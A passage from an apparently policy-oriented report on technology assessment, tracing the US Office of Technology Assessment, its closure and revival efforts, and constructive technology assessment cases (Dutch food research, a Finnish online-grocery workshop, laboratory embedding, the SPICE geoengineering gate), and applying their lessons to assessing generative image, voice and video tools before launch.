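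A House and a Senate subcommittee on copyright asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to investigate home copying. *Copyright and Home Copying* appeared in October 1989, at least 20 months after work began. An economist from the Brookings Institution chaired the advisory panel, which included the president of the record industry's trade association, an executive from the electronics industry's association and a representative of Consumers Union.

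Few Americans had used a digital recorder, so OTA studied what they already did with cassettes. It commissioned a survey of 1,500 people in the autumn of 1988. Forty percent of Americans over age ten had taped recorded music in the past year, and together they taped more than a billion pieces a year. People who taped and people who didn't both thought it acceptable to copy music for oneself or a friend, as long as nobody sold the copies.

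The record industry wanted a dollar estimate of its losses, but OTA declined to give one because it thought a survey could not produce a reliable figure, according to *Music enthusiast or lawbreaker?* in Quirk's. The survey's designers decided to ask how many sales home taping displaced and how many it stimulated. OTA's economic analysis also compared the industry's losses from taping with what consumers would lose if Congress restricted it. Someone assessing a tool that imitates illustrators could use almost the same approach by asking customers which commissions they had cancelled, which pictures they would never have paid for, and which artists they had discovered through the tool.

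In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which required digital recorders to block copies of copies, put a royalty on recorders and blank media, and protected consumers from lawsuits over private copying. These terms came mostly from the companies. Manufacturers and record companies had agreed on the copying controls in summer 1989, before OTA published its study. A bill in the Congressional Record (1990) would have written those controls into law. The chairman of the House copyright subcommittee, which had asked for OTA's study, protested in the Congressional Record that the bill was drafted in a way that would keep it from his committee. Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony in 1990 because they were unhappy that the deal gave them no royalties, and the settlement cleared the way for the royalty in the act.

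OTA therefore produced good evidence before the product was common, as a pre-release assessment must, but there is little sign that the evidence changed the outcome. OTA had no role in the negotiations, and its client was not certain to handle the bill.

### The criticisms and the replies

Friends and opponents of OTA complained most often that it was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, said its reports came out after Congress had written the laws they were meant to inform. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted to Leary that this sometimes happened, but said staff also testified and wrote interim papers. Another former staff member told The New Atlantis that OTA worked on "termites in the basement", meaning problems that do their damage slowly.

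That answer is fair for nuclear waste, which Congress has debated for decades, but less convincing for generative media. If OTA had begun a full study when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025, it would have finished between September 2026 and March 2027. By September 2026, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5.

Critics also said that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies, a complaint that Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, reported from colleagues as early as 1979. Events after the closure give some evidence against it. Congress's requests to the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, rose from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but fell back to the old level by 2001. The General Accounting Office published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020. So nobody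 took over most of OTA's work, which suggests that other bodies had not already been doing it. Congress also seems not to have missed that work enough to pay someone else for it.

The accusation of political bias did OTA the most lasting harm. It arose mainly from reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper by a physicist working under contract, who thought a working shield was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent it to three outside experts, who praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage generally approved of OTA's quality controls but thought that staff had wanted to discredit the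 plan.

Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, said OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed. He may well have been right about the physics, but OTA had prepared the 1984 paper without the usual advisory panel and could not show that it had given supporters of the plan a hearing. OTA was also pessimistic in a more careful report in 1985 and in a third in 1988, which was about 900 pages long in its classified version. Republicans continued to resent the office.

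Richard Sclove, who wrote about OTA for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, raised a different objection. He argued that OTA's manner gave a false impression of objectivity, since choosing which effects to study is already a value judgement. He also thought that it dealt unevenly with ethical and social effects and neglected the informed views of laypeople. One former staff member called the complaint about participation "outrageous". *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a Republican congressman's tribute to the office, reports that nearly 15,000 people took part in a single study of offshore energy. Both sides have a point, because OTA consulted widely but mostly through organised groups. Consultation of that kind could miss people whom no such group represents, such as a teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude picture of her.

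### Neutral and without defenders

OTA's caution helped it survive the 1980s. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the institutions experts work for explain how they behave. An adviser in the executive branch usually serves one boss and can gain by helping that boss win. OTA served committees run by rivals, under a board split equally between the two parties. Neutrality was its safest strategy, because a report that delighted one side could lose it the support of the other.

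The same strategy left few people with a reason to fight for the office. Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Because OTA worked for committee leaders, most junior members had never dealt with it. Many of the Republicans elected in 1994 barely knew it existed.

Bimber also noted, in a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), that OTA's role was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of its sister agencies. Congress relies on the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates when it considers bills. Even members who dislike the estimates therefore need that office, whereas no bill had to wait for an OTA study.

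The Federation of American Scientists similarly concludes that OTA won trust but closed for lack of demand. By Houghton's count, however, OTA served between 30 and 60 committees and subcommittees every year, so demand was healthy among the people who could order studies, though missing among those who would later vote on the budget.

### The closure in 1995

A few conservatives tried and failed to end OTA's funding in 1993. In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut the government, starting with Congress itself. Senator Connie Mack of Florida helped lead the effort against OTA.

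The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 1996 eliminated the office. The committee said the Congressional Research Service or the General Accounting Office should take over any necessary OTA functions. Ron Packard, who managed this part of the budget, told the House that OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies did the same thing.

On the House floor, Amo Houghton offered a compromise amendment that would have moved OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Accounts differ on whether it passed. The Congressional Research Service writes that it did not, but also quotes a report in which a Senate committee wrote that the House had adopted such a transfer. The committee argued against the transfer, so the House had probably approved it in some form.

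The Senate committee thought that the merger would damage the Congressional Research Service, whose methods and management were quite different from OTA's. Some senators wanted to keep OTA as it was. Daniel Inouye argued that the other agencies employed auditors, budget analysts and researchers who could not easily take on specialised scientific work, and that those agencies also faced cuts. Senator Ernest Hollings proposed an amendment to preserve the office, but it failed.

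The final bill included neither rescue proposal and provided only $3.6 million for an orderly closure. OTA closed on 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the bill four days later for reasons unrelated to OTA, mainly that Congress was funding itself before the rest of the government. He signed a replacement in November. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law but has no money or staff.

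Packard's praise suggests that dissatisfaction with OTA's work was not the main reason for the closure. Money was not the main reason either, since OTA cost about 1% of what Congress spent on itself and Houghton's plan would have saved nearly a third of that. Closing OTA completely let the Republicans prove, as a smaller cut could not, that they would abolish a whole agency, beginning with one of Congress's own.

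Older grievances probably influenced the choice to close OTA and leave the other agencies open, which symbolism doesn't explain. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans considered the office too liberal, although they rarely said so in public, and its slow reports and small circle of users made it easy to close. These motives are hard to separate, since a politician who resented the missile defence studies could cite duplication instead.

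### What took its place

Congress slowly built a substitute for OTA inside the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). After years of pilot projects, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 with 49 staff and planned for as many as 140. The team's advantage over OTA is that it belongs to an agency Congress needs for other purposes. Still, Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argues that the team will grow only if legislators come to trust it and committees come to depend on it.

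GAO published a two-page briefing on deepfakes in February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. In a second briefing, in March 2024, it warned that tools for detecting deepfakes worked poorly outside the laboratory. Three longer assessments of generative AI followed in 2024 and 2025. In the last, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, GAO found it difficult to be definite about the risks, partly because developers did not disclose important technical information, a problem OTA would also have had.

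Several European parliaments also built similar offices. Houghton listed Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community among those that had copied or adapted OTA's style. Some have worked much faster. Germany's office, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs for the national parliament, published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release.

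The European Parliament's technology assessment panel commissioned a study of deepfakes, published in July 2021. The study divided the problem into the technology, the making of a fake, its circulation, its target and its audience, and proposed measures for each. This approach gives a fuller account of the harm than testing the model alone can. The European Commission had proposed requiring people who use AI to make deepfakes to label them three months before the study appeared, so that rule cannot have come from the study.

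These offices can also lose their state funding. Denmark's Board of Technology was famous for asking panels of ordinary citizens to question experts and write their own conclusions. The Danish state withdrew its funding at the end of 2011, and the board survived only by becoming an independent foundation. Britain's parliamentary office, by contrast, began on charitable donations in 1989. Parliament took over the cost in 1993, and the office became permanent in 2001.

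### Attempts to bring OTA back

Members of Congress have been trying to revive OTA for most of the time since it closed. Fifteen of them, including two Republicans, asked for its funding in December 2015, according to *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Ambrose, 2016). In 2019 the House approved $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final budget left it out. In September 2019, members of both parties proposed a modernised version, which the Office of Sen. Thom Tillis (2019) presented as a response to concerns about data privacy and AI. Supporters introduced a bill in 2023, and Takano (2024) and Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) requested $6 million again.

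The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, published in July 2026, would give GAO's existing team a basis in statute, so that it no longer depended on instructions attached to each year's budget. The commission was still looking for sponsors when it published the draft. The commission's companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser.

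The latest bill to revive OTA, H.R. 10946, was introduced in late October 2026 with a Republican among its sponsors. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that it would create a Congressional Office of Technology, required to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, and Congress had about two months left to pass it.

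The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness, and it might win the office support among ordinary members. But two weeks is enough time to summarise research, not to run a survey like the one on home taping. A scientist on a one-year loan would also leave before a typical OTA study was finished. If the new office did only quick work, critics could fairly say that it duplicated the Congressional Research Service, which already specialises in quick answers. The office would need a permanent staff for longer studies and a separate team for urgent questions.

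### Keeping an assessor funded and independent

OTA's history suggests that an assessment office's staff should be protected from the people who oversee them. Board members should not choose analysts or advisory panels, and the office should have the right to publish findings its clients dislike. OTA had largely achieved this by 1980, but its funding was never protected, because Congress both received its reports and decided every year whether to keep paying for them.

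A fixed budget for several years would help, though a later legislature can usually cancel it. A levy on developers could also fund the work. Under the DSA, the largest platforms already pay an annual fee for their supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A fee capped by profit raises nothing from a developer that loses money, so the levy should depend on revenue or users. Developers should pay it through the treasury or a regulator at a rate set in law, because otherwise the assessor might fear offending those that pay the most.

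The office would be safest from closure if somebody needed its work to do their own. For example, a law could require a regulator to consult the office's latest study of voice cloning before accepting a developer's assessment of a new voice cloner. Closing the office would then disrupt the regulator, and developers who wanted a prompt answer would have a reason to defend the office.

### What such an office could do about a launch

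Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* suggests that an office like OTA could have identified the risks of generative AI before ChatGPT, and of deepfakes before they spread widely on social media. It probably could have, but legislators lacked agreement and urgency more than they lacked warnings. GAO and the European Parliament's panel described deepfakes early, yet Congress did not pass a national law against publishing intimate deepfakes until 2025, five years after GAO's first briefing.

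An office on OTA's model could do even less about a particular product. Developers would not have to tell it about upcoming launches, and it would have no right to test their tools. OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, but it apparently never did, and a subpoena is useful only if the office knows what to ask for. If the office did learn of a dangerous launch, it could warn a committee but could not stop the release.

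Such an office would be more useful between launches, when it could study classes of tools. It could survey several thousand people every year, asking whether anyone had made a sexual image of them, cloned their voice or sent them a forged receipt. No single developer has much reason to pay for this, and a company cannot get the same information from its own logs, because the victims are often not its users. Someone assessing the next image generator could then start from measured rates of harm and consider whether the new features would raise or lower them. An OTA study cost about $500,000, or a little over $1 million in today's money, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

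The office could also collect developers' published assessments and compare their predictions with what happened. A company that repeatedly and wrongly rated a risk "low" would find it harder to persuade a regulator the next time. To examine a tool before release, though, the office would need powers Congress never gave OTA: advance notice of launches, confidential access to the product, and enough time to report. Someone else, usually a regulator, would also have to be able to act on its findings while the launch could still be stopped. The other way to reach a product early is to work with its designers, as in constructive technology assessment, but this depends on the developer's cooperation.

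## Assessing a technology while it is being designed: constructive technology assessment

In constructive technology assessment (CTA), assessors join the designers while the design can still change. They bring developers together with the people a technology will affect and try to get both to work on the design, whereas OTA's analysts wrote for legislators. Researchers have been trying this since the 1980s, on subjects such as food, transport and nanotechnology. Participants usually learned something, but there is much less evidence that products changed.

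### The Dutch origin

*Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) traces constructive technology assessment (CTA) to a Dutch government memorandum of 1984. The government was dissatisfied with expert forecasts of a technology's impacts. It wanted assessment to feed into decisions continuously and to help users work out what they needed from a technology. In 1986 it set up the Netherlands Organisation Technology Assessment (NOTA), which developed CTA as one of several approaches.

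The founders of CTA objected to a division of labour that they traced to the industrial revolution. Engineers, companies and some ministries promote new technology, while other ministries and the public deal with its effects. The second group gets involved late and knows less. Conventional assessors worked for this second group and warned it about technologies that others had already designed, which led some developers to call the assessors' work "technology harassment".

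The two groups also tend to misread each other. A developer often treats a question about side effects as an obstacle and answers by repeating the technology's promise, which provokes sharper criticism. CTA's theorists call people in the developer's position "enactors" and the others "comparative selectors", who can weigh several options and are not especially attached to the developer's technology. The same organisation can take either role. Greenpeace Germany, usually a critic, became an enactor when it worked with scientists and a company on an environmentally friendly fridge.

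In *Taming the Golem*, Heiskanen (2005) explains constructive technology assessment (CTA) by analogy with evolution. Companies and universities produce new variants of a technology, and markets and society select among them. CTA is meant to ease Collingridge's dilemma by moving some of the selection earlier, so that critics can influence which variants designers produce.

*The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) lists three strategies for this kind of assessment. A government can set a standard that existing products cannot meet, so that companies have to invent something better. It can also protect a small trial with real users before the technology has to compete on the open market. Or someone can create places where developers and outsiders meet, as most of the experiments below did.

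CTA has no fixed goal such as less pollution or more privacy. Schot expects participants to decide what is desirable as they go along, and proposes three criteria for judging the process. Participants should anticipate social effects regularly, recognise that technical choices are also social ones, and learn from each other, ideally also questioning the demands the product is supposed to meet. A process could satisfy all three criteria without changing the product, so while they are sensible for a discussion, they are not enough for judging whether an assessment affected a release decision.

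### How the procedure works

Arie Rip, one of CTA's founders, and Douglas Robinson worked out a fuller procedure in the 2000s, when the Dutch research programme NanoNed paid for CTA of nanotechnology. The analyst begins by visiting laboratories, attending conferences and sitting in on the meetings where researchers plan future work. Robinson did this for several years in a European network of nanotechnology institutes, helped by being able to offer the scientists publications they found useful. The analyst has to know enough to be worth talking to but should remain a visitor, because the scientists may otherwise come to treat her as one of their own or as someone who provides a service to them.

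The analyst then looks for developments that are becoming hard to reverse. These often arise because people depend on each other's choices, as Haico te Kulve found when he studied nanotechnology in food packaging. Producers and retailers were reluctant to invest because they didn't know whether consumers would accept the packaging or how governments would regulate it. Without some intervention, they would probably all have kept waiting for someone else to act.

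From this diagnosis the analyst writes scenarios. Te Kulve wrote three, each starting with an attempt to break the deadlock:

- Academic and industrial researchers collaborate, but produce only niche applications.
- Health and safety concerns make strict regulation likely. Small companies leave the field, while the big ones welcome the certainty and proceed cautiously.
- A consortium persuades consumer organisations and risk researchers to join by offering them some influence over the technology. Their presence makes the work more legitimate and attracts further support.

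Each scenario follows the parties' reactions to one another, which makes it more useful for making decisions than speculation about a distant future. It also includes developments the enactors would not expect, because they tend to imagine a straight path from the laboratory to the customer.

Enactors and comparative selectors discuss the scenarios at a workshop. A company can consider changing its strategy there without committing itself, and a regulator or campaigner can explain how they would respond. Participants will ignore a scenario that doesn't reflect their own concerns, so the early fieldwork is important. Afterwards the analyst interviews participants and, where possible, stays in the field to see whether their strategies change.

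The NanoNed researchers held almost twenty workshops. Participants valued finding out what others were planning. The less successful workshops were those where little was at stake. Nanotechnologists had regarded the social scientists as intruders in 2004 but welcomed them by the early 2010s. Rip and Robinson attributed this change mainly to outside pressure, as people worried about the risks of nanotechnology and called for responsible development.

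They did not claim that the workshops had produced better technology. They thought it was too early to tell, and that nobody could attribute an improvement to the workshops in any case. Their position is honest, but it leaves open whether almost twenty workshops changed any product.

### Results in Dutch industry

An earlier Dutch project produced more tangible results. In 1993 the government began a programme to develop technologies that would use far fewer resources, and one part of it looked for protein foods that could replace meat. Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist-Brocades supported the work. According to Schot, representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times and agreed on minimum standards for the new foods. The meetings showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, which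 helped redirect their research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes.

This is good evidence that affected groups can influence development when companies want their help. Consumers would not buy a meat substitute that tasted bad, so the companies gained by listening to them. The case is weaker evidence of what a company will do when outsiders ask for something that would reduce its sales. Schot also notes that the participants never discussed the values people attach to food, and that the consultation would not continue during the later research.

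Most other projects in the same programme included no users or citizens. Their managers needed money from businesses and felt pressure to offer them promising technical options.

NOTA's large project, PRISMA, encouraged companies to adopt cleaner technology. Some began to consider environmental effects when designing products, and ministries shifted their support towards preventing pollution instead of filtering it at the end. But the companies mostly chose small, easy changes and did not produce more radical designs, which would have required talking to environmental groups and users. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA, later renamed the Rathenau Institute, concentrated on serving parliament and organising public debates. It had largely stopped practising CTA within a decade of promoting it.

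### The Finnish trial on online groceries

Eva Heiskanen and her colleagues tried CTA in Finland, where nobody had used it before. They chose to assess online grocery shopping, which was still new. Online shopping might reduce car journeys, or it might add delivery vans to the roads and put local shops out of business. The organisers invited 200 people to a workshop in May 2002, and 31 came. They included managers from the two largest retail chains, technology developers, researchers, environmental and consumer groups, and six ordinary consumers. The most successful online grocer did not send anyone.

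On the first of two evenings, the group discussed the possibilities and dangers of online grocery shopping, and on the second they designed alternatives. One was a corner shop that would keep a small stock and let customers order everything else online. Another was to deliver groceries, medicines and post together, which Finnish law largely prohibited.

Heiskanen found that the discussion changed how some participants talked. A consumer who had begun by asking whether technical development was humane ended by describing how an online service for local food might help struggling farms. A retail manager admitted to some "tunnel vision". But when the researchers interviewed seven participants about six months later, they found that the workshop had hardly affected their work. One business representative estimated that 95% of the ideas were old ones that companies had already rejected as infeasible,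 another 2% were ones his company had considered and abandoned, and 3% were new to him.

By the time Heiskanen published the results in 2005, nobody had implemented any of the ideas. The clearest influence was on a manager at Tradeka, a cooperative chain with many small shops, who hadn't attended but received the summary report. The chain then published a previously withheld plan to combine local shops with online ordering. Mergers and foreign competition soon pushed such plans aside.

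Bad timing probably explains part of this, since the dotcom boom had ended and several online grocers had closed or suspended their services. The trial's design also mattered, because two evenings were enough to produce ideas but nobody at the workshop had the job of carrying them out. Heiskanen thought that she and her colleagues should have worked harder to build a lasting coalition. Some participants also felt that the instruction to be "constructive" had left them trying to save online shopping when they wanted to question it. A workshop on a voice cloner could have the same problem if the organisers asked only how to improve the tool and never whether to release it.

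### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University used a different method to get involved early in design. He placed social scientists in laboratories to ask researchers about their decisions as they made them. Fisher had first spent 33 months in an engineering laboratory himself, where he developed a set of questions about what the researchers were trying to do, what problems they had met, what they could do differently and whom the work might affect.

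The US National Science Foundation gave him $540,000 in 2009 to test the method in 20 studies, according to CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*. The project eventually coordinated 30 studies, each meant to last twelve weeks, in laboratories in 13 countries. The laboratories worked in areas such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience, and their staff were free to ignore anything raised in the conversations.

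In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2012) report that many scientists began the conversations by denying that they had choices to make. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told the political scientist Shannon Conley. After going through the questions with her, a researcher there exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Another director told a visiting philosopher, half jokingly, that she made people think about things they were "not supposed to think about".

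In his final report on the project, published on the grants database Grantome, Fisher wrote that participants in 93% of the studies came to see their work differently. Discussion of values increased in 83%, and researchers changed their procedures or research direction in 66%, or about 20 of the 30. The results depended heavily on how much the social scientists used Fisher's questions. Eleven used them frequently, and all eleven recorded practical changes. Another eleven used them infrequently, and about nine of those recorded changes. Nobody recorded any in the eight studies that did not use the questions to structure the collaboration.

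These figures are the best quantitative evidence that outsiders working inside a laboratory can influence its technical work, and they suggest that structured, repeated questions work better than general conversation. But the social scientists chose whether to use the method, and those in friendly laboratories may have found it easier both to ask the questions and to get results. They also recorded the changes themselves, and those who used the questions most may have looked hardest for an effect.

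On Grantome, Fisher gives two examples of these changes, a new approach to a failed experiment and a treatment process shortened by almost 15 hours. Both helped the laboratory, but neither obviously helped anyone outside it. Fisher argues that creativity and social responsibility can reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a developer needs outside scrutiny most when the two conflict. The laboratories he studied were also doing early research, so none of the studies tested whether an embedded social scientist could delay a commercial launch.

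### SPICE: a gate that stopped a test

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) shows what happens when a participatory process has some power. Its researchers were studying whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. They planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a hose held by a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but critics saw the test as a first step towards altering the climate.

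The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the project's main funder, required the team to pass a stage gate, or checkpoint, before the test. A panel that included social scientists asked the team to show that the test would be safe and lawful. The team also had to explain the test's purpose clearly, consider how others might later use the technology, and find out what the public and interested groups thought of it. In 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and legality but wanted more work on the other requirements. EPSRC postponed the test, which had been planned for that October.

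Researchers asked members of the public about the project and found that almost all were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with spraying particles into the stratosphere. An ordinary safety review of the hose and balloon would not have revealed this difference.

The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Cressey's *Canceled* describes a second problem that the test had by then. Before the researchers proposed SPICE, one of its engineers, Hugh Hunt, had applied for a patent on similar equipment with Peter Davidson, a consultant who had also been an adviser at the workshop where the project originated. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, said the team had learned the details only a year into the project, and called the application a potentially significant conflict of interest. Davidson insisted that he had told EPSRC he might have intellectual property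 in this area. Nobody accused either man of acting improperly.

Participants gave different weight to the two problems. Hunt blamed the gate, saying in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, "They've taken a very long time and we've decided we've had enough of waiting." Peter Cox, a climate scientist who had directed the original workshop, said in a statement to the Science Media Centre that the team had never cleared the gate and that this was reason enough to postpone the test. Watson told Cressey that a field trial was "somewhat premature" without agreed rules for such experiments. According to *A charter for geoengineering*, he also considered the patent dispute a decisive factor in the cancellation.

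EPSRC postponed the test in 2011 because the panel wanted more work, so the gate caused that delay. The cancellation is harder to attribute. The test was supposed to supply data for the project's computer models and lost value as the project went on, so Watson's team thought any further postponement would amount to cancelling it. The gate had used up much of the available time, and the patent dispute gave the team another reason not to wait. The test might have gone ahead later in 2012 if the patent had never existed. Without the gate, it would probably have taken place in October 2011, about when the team was learning the details of the patent.

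SPICE is therefore good evidence that a gate can delay a project, but weaker evidence that it can stop one. The gate worked because EPSRC was funding the project. A company that develops an image generator with its own money has no such funder to satisfy.

Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and his colleague Richard Owen later identified mistakes in how EPSRC had used the gate. Watson quoted them in *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011), a post on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer. They thought the framework should have been in place before anyone conceived the project, nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria, and the social research should have had people and money earlier. A software company that promises customers a launch date before its product has met the criteria would repeat the mistake of announcing a date too early, on a larger scale.

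### The criticisms and the replies

The most damaging criticism of CTA is that people learn but decisions stay the same, as happened in the Finnish trial. Defenders reply that learning is the purpose, that technologies take decades to develop, and that a warning can be useful even if the future turns out differently. This is partly right, because companies that have heard their critics may make better choices years later. But if learning is enough, almost no CTA exercise can fail. Someone who wants to protect people from a voice cloner due out next month needs a more specific prediction, such as which features the process is likely to change and by when. The protein project and some of Fisher's laboratories would have passed such a test.

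Companies also join when it suits them. Nanotechnologists became interested when they feared a public backlash, and Heiskanen observes that not everyone wants to discover social problems in their own technology or reveal their plans. People speak more freely when they take part by choice, but voluntary participation also means that CTA will mostly reach careful developers and those under public pressure. A developer whose product depends on ignoring the people it harms has a strong reason to stay away.

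Whether weaker groups get a real say is more disputed. *TA as a Theory-driven Intervention Strategy*, a German analysis, argues that the theory of CTA neglects power structures, although CTA practitioners take them very seriously. Rip and Robinson defended their choice to invite mainly organisations that could act on the results. They argued that public consultations with people who have little influence can easily become empty exercises, and that nobody should fault CTA for lacking democracy when its aim is better technology.

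That defence is reasonable for food packaging, where retailers and consumer organisations could represent most of the people affected. It is less convincing for non-consensual intimate imagery, where inviting only organisations could leave out the victims, as with OTA's consultations. Inviting the people affected does not guarantee them influence, either. In 1996 the Dutch government opened a year of public discussion about expanding Rotterdam's harbour. Many senior officials and industry representatives withheld their comments until the open discussion was over, and 71% of the participants surveyed said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. Schot nevertheless credits the process with adding environmental measures and studies to the final decision to build.

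Leaving people out can also undo an agreement. In France, researchers and local groups worked together to design a field trial of genetically modified vines. About five years later, in August 2010, opponents of genetic modification destroyed the vines. The people who had helped design the trial could not speak for everyone who objected to it.

Finally, the people who run these experiments usually evaluate them too. Heiskanen acknowledges this about her own trial, although a steering group with business and campaign representatives took part in its evaluation. The same problem affects the nanotechnology workshops and Fisher's laboratories. This is no reason to dismiss the organisers' evidence, since they know the field best and some have reported disappointing results. But they have mostly left open whether the product changed. An outside evaluator could settle this by comparing the product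 with a dated record of the developer's original plans.

### Participation in generative AI

AI companies have tried several forms of public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. In March 2024 it adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

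Both exercises were quick, and both affected rules that real products follow, which the Finnish workshop did not do. But unlike in CTA, the participants answered questions that the company had chosen, about rules for a system they could not redesign, and the company decided which answers to adopt. A random sample of 1,000 people is also a poor way to learn about harm to a small group. If 2% of them had been victims of intimate deepfakes, the company would have heard from about 20 victims, and might not have asked them about the deepfakes.

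OpenAI worked more closely with one affected group when it developed Sora, its video generator. From February 2024 it gave artists and filmmakers early access and asked for their feedback. That November, some of them published a tool that let anyone use the unreleased generator. They complained that hundreds of artists were testing the product without pay and needed OpenAI's approval to show anything they made with it. OpenAI shut off access within hours. It said that participation was voluntary and that artists had helped it choose features and safeguards. It released Sora about two weeks later.

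Both accounts may be true. Artists could have improved the tool without having any say in whether OpenAI should release it or what the company should pay the people whose work such tools imitate. OpenAI had selected artists who wanted to use a video generator, so the group was unlikely to represent those who feared losing work to one.

### Adapting CTA to a fast and secret product

The Dutch researchers could spend years getting to know nanotechnology because the products were years away. A developer may build a voice cloner in six weeks and tell nobody outside the company until launch. Six weeks is half the length of one of Fisher's laboratory studies and a small fraction of the time Robinson spent becoming familiar to the scientists he studied.

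Most of the preparation would therefore have to happen before the project starts. Assessors could study voice cloning in general, hold open workshops about it and keep a standing panel of people who know the likely harms, such as fraud investigators, voice actors and people whose voices have already been copied. When a developer begins a new product, the panel could meet within days. The workshops would be useful even if no developer attended, because panel members could use them to consult the people they represent.

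Secrecy makes that consultation difficult later on. A developer will want the panel to sign confidentiality agreements, and a voice actor who has signed one cannot ask other actors what they think of the product. The agreements should therefore expire at launch, when the panel could publish what it asked for and how the developer responded. The developer should pay panel members but not choose them, for the same reason that OTA's board stopped choosing advisory panels.

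Somebody also has to be present when the designers make decisions. An embedded social scientist would need to work at the company permanently and move from one product to the next, since a six-week project would be too short to win the designers' trust. Fisher's results suggest that this person should ask a fixed set of questions often, perhaps at every weekly design meeting.

A change can be much easier to make during design than after launch. Suppose a fraud investigator asks in the first week how the tool will check that a speaker has agreed to have their voice copied. The designers could require the speaker to read aloud a new sentence generated by the tool, which someone with only an old recording could not easily do. At that stage they would only have to change a plan. Adding the requirement after launch would break the product for customers who have built their work around uploading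 recordings, and the company would have to explain to them why it had allowed uploads.

The designers might also refuse. The panel would then need someone who had set conditions before the project began and could delay the launch until the developer met them, as EPSRC delayed the balloon. The developer would have to leave the launch date open until then. Few companies would voluntarily accept this for a product they expected to be profitable. The maker of an app for undressing classmates would never invite the panel in, so CTA cannot replace a legal duty or a ban for the developers who most need one.

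## Predicting the effects of an image, voice or video tool

A panel of fraud investigators and voice actors can tell designers what might go wrong with a voice cloner. Whoever decides on the launch also needs to know how often it is likely to go wrong, and for whom. An assessor can work towards an answer in five steps:

1. List the people the tool could affect, including those who will never use it.
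2. Describe what people are likely to do with it, both good and bad.
3. Estimate how often they will do each of these things.
4. Test how well the safeguards stop the harmful ones.
5. Write down what observation after launch would prove the forecast wrong.

Assessors can consult experts' lists of harms, ask members of the public to write stories about the future, attack the safeguards through red teaming, or run a trial with a limited number of users. The first two methods help mostly with steps 1 and 2, and the last two with steps 3 and 4. None of them covers step 5, which assessors often leave out.

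### Who is affected and what people will do

The quickest way to start is with a list of risks compiled by experts. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, describe several, including one for image generators that Bird and colleagues compiled from published research. It covers three kinds of risk (discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and false information) and six groups of people: developers, the sources of the training data, the people that data describes, users, other affected parties and regulators. An assessor who works through all six groups will at least consider people such as an illustrator whose pictures were used to train the model or a stranger in an uploaded photograph. But the list doesn't show which harms will be common, and it includes only those researchers had already thought of.

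In August and September 2023, Kieslich and his colleagues recruited 156 residents of EU countries through a survey platform. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third had worked in jobs such as journalism or copywriting, and a third worked in information technology. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harmed the news. The researchers discarded 20 stories that were off the topic and 17 that a chatbot seemed to have written, which left 119.

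Harm to people's well-being, such as harassment with fake pictures, came up mainly in the news consumers' stories and only marginally in those of the other two groups. The content creators focused on the quality of journalism. A company that consults only its own engineers may therefore hear little about harassment.

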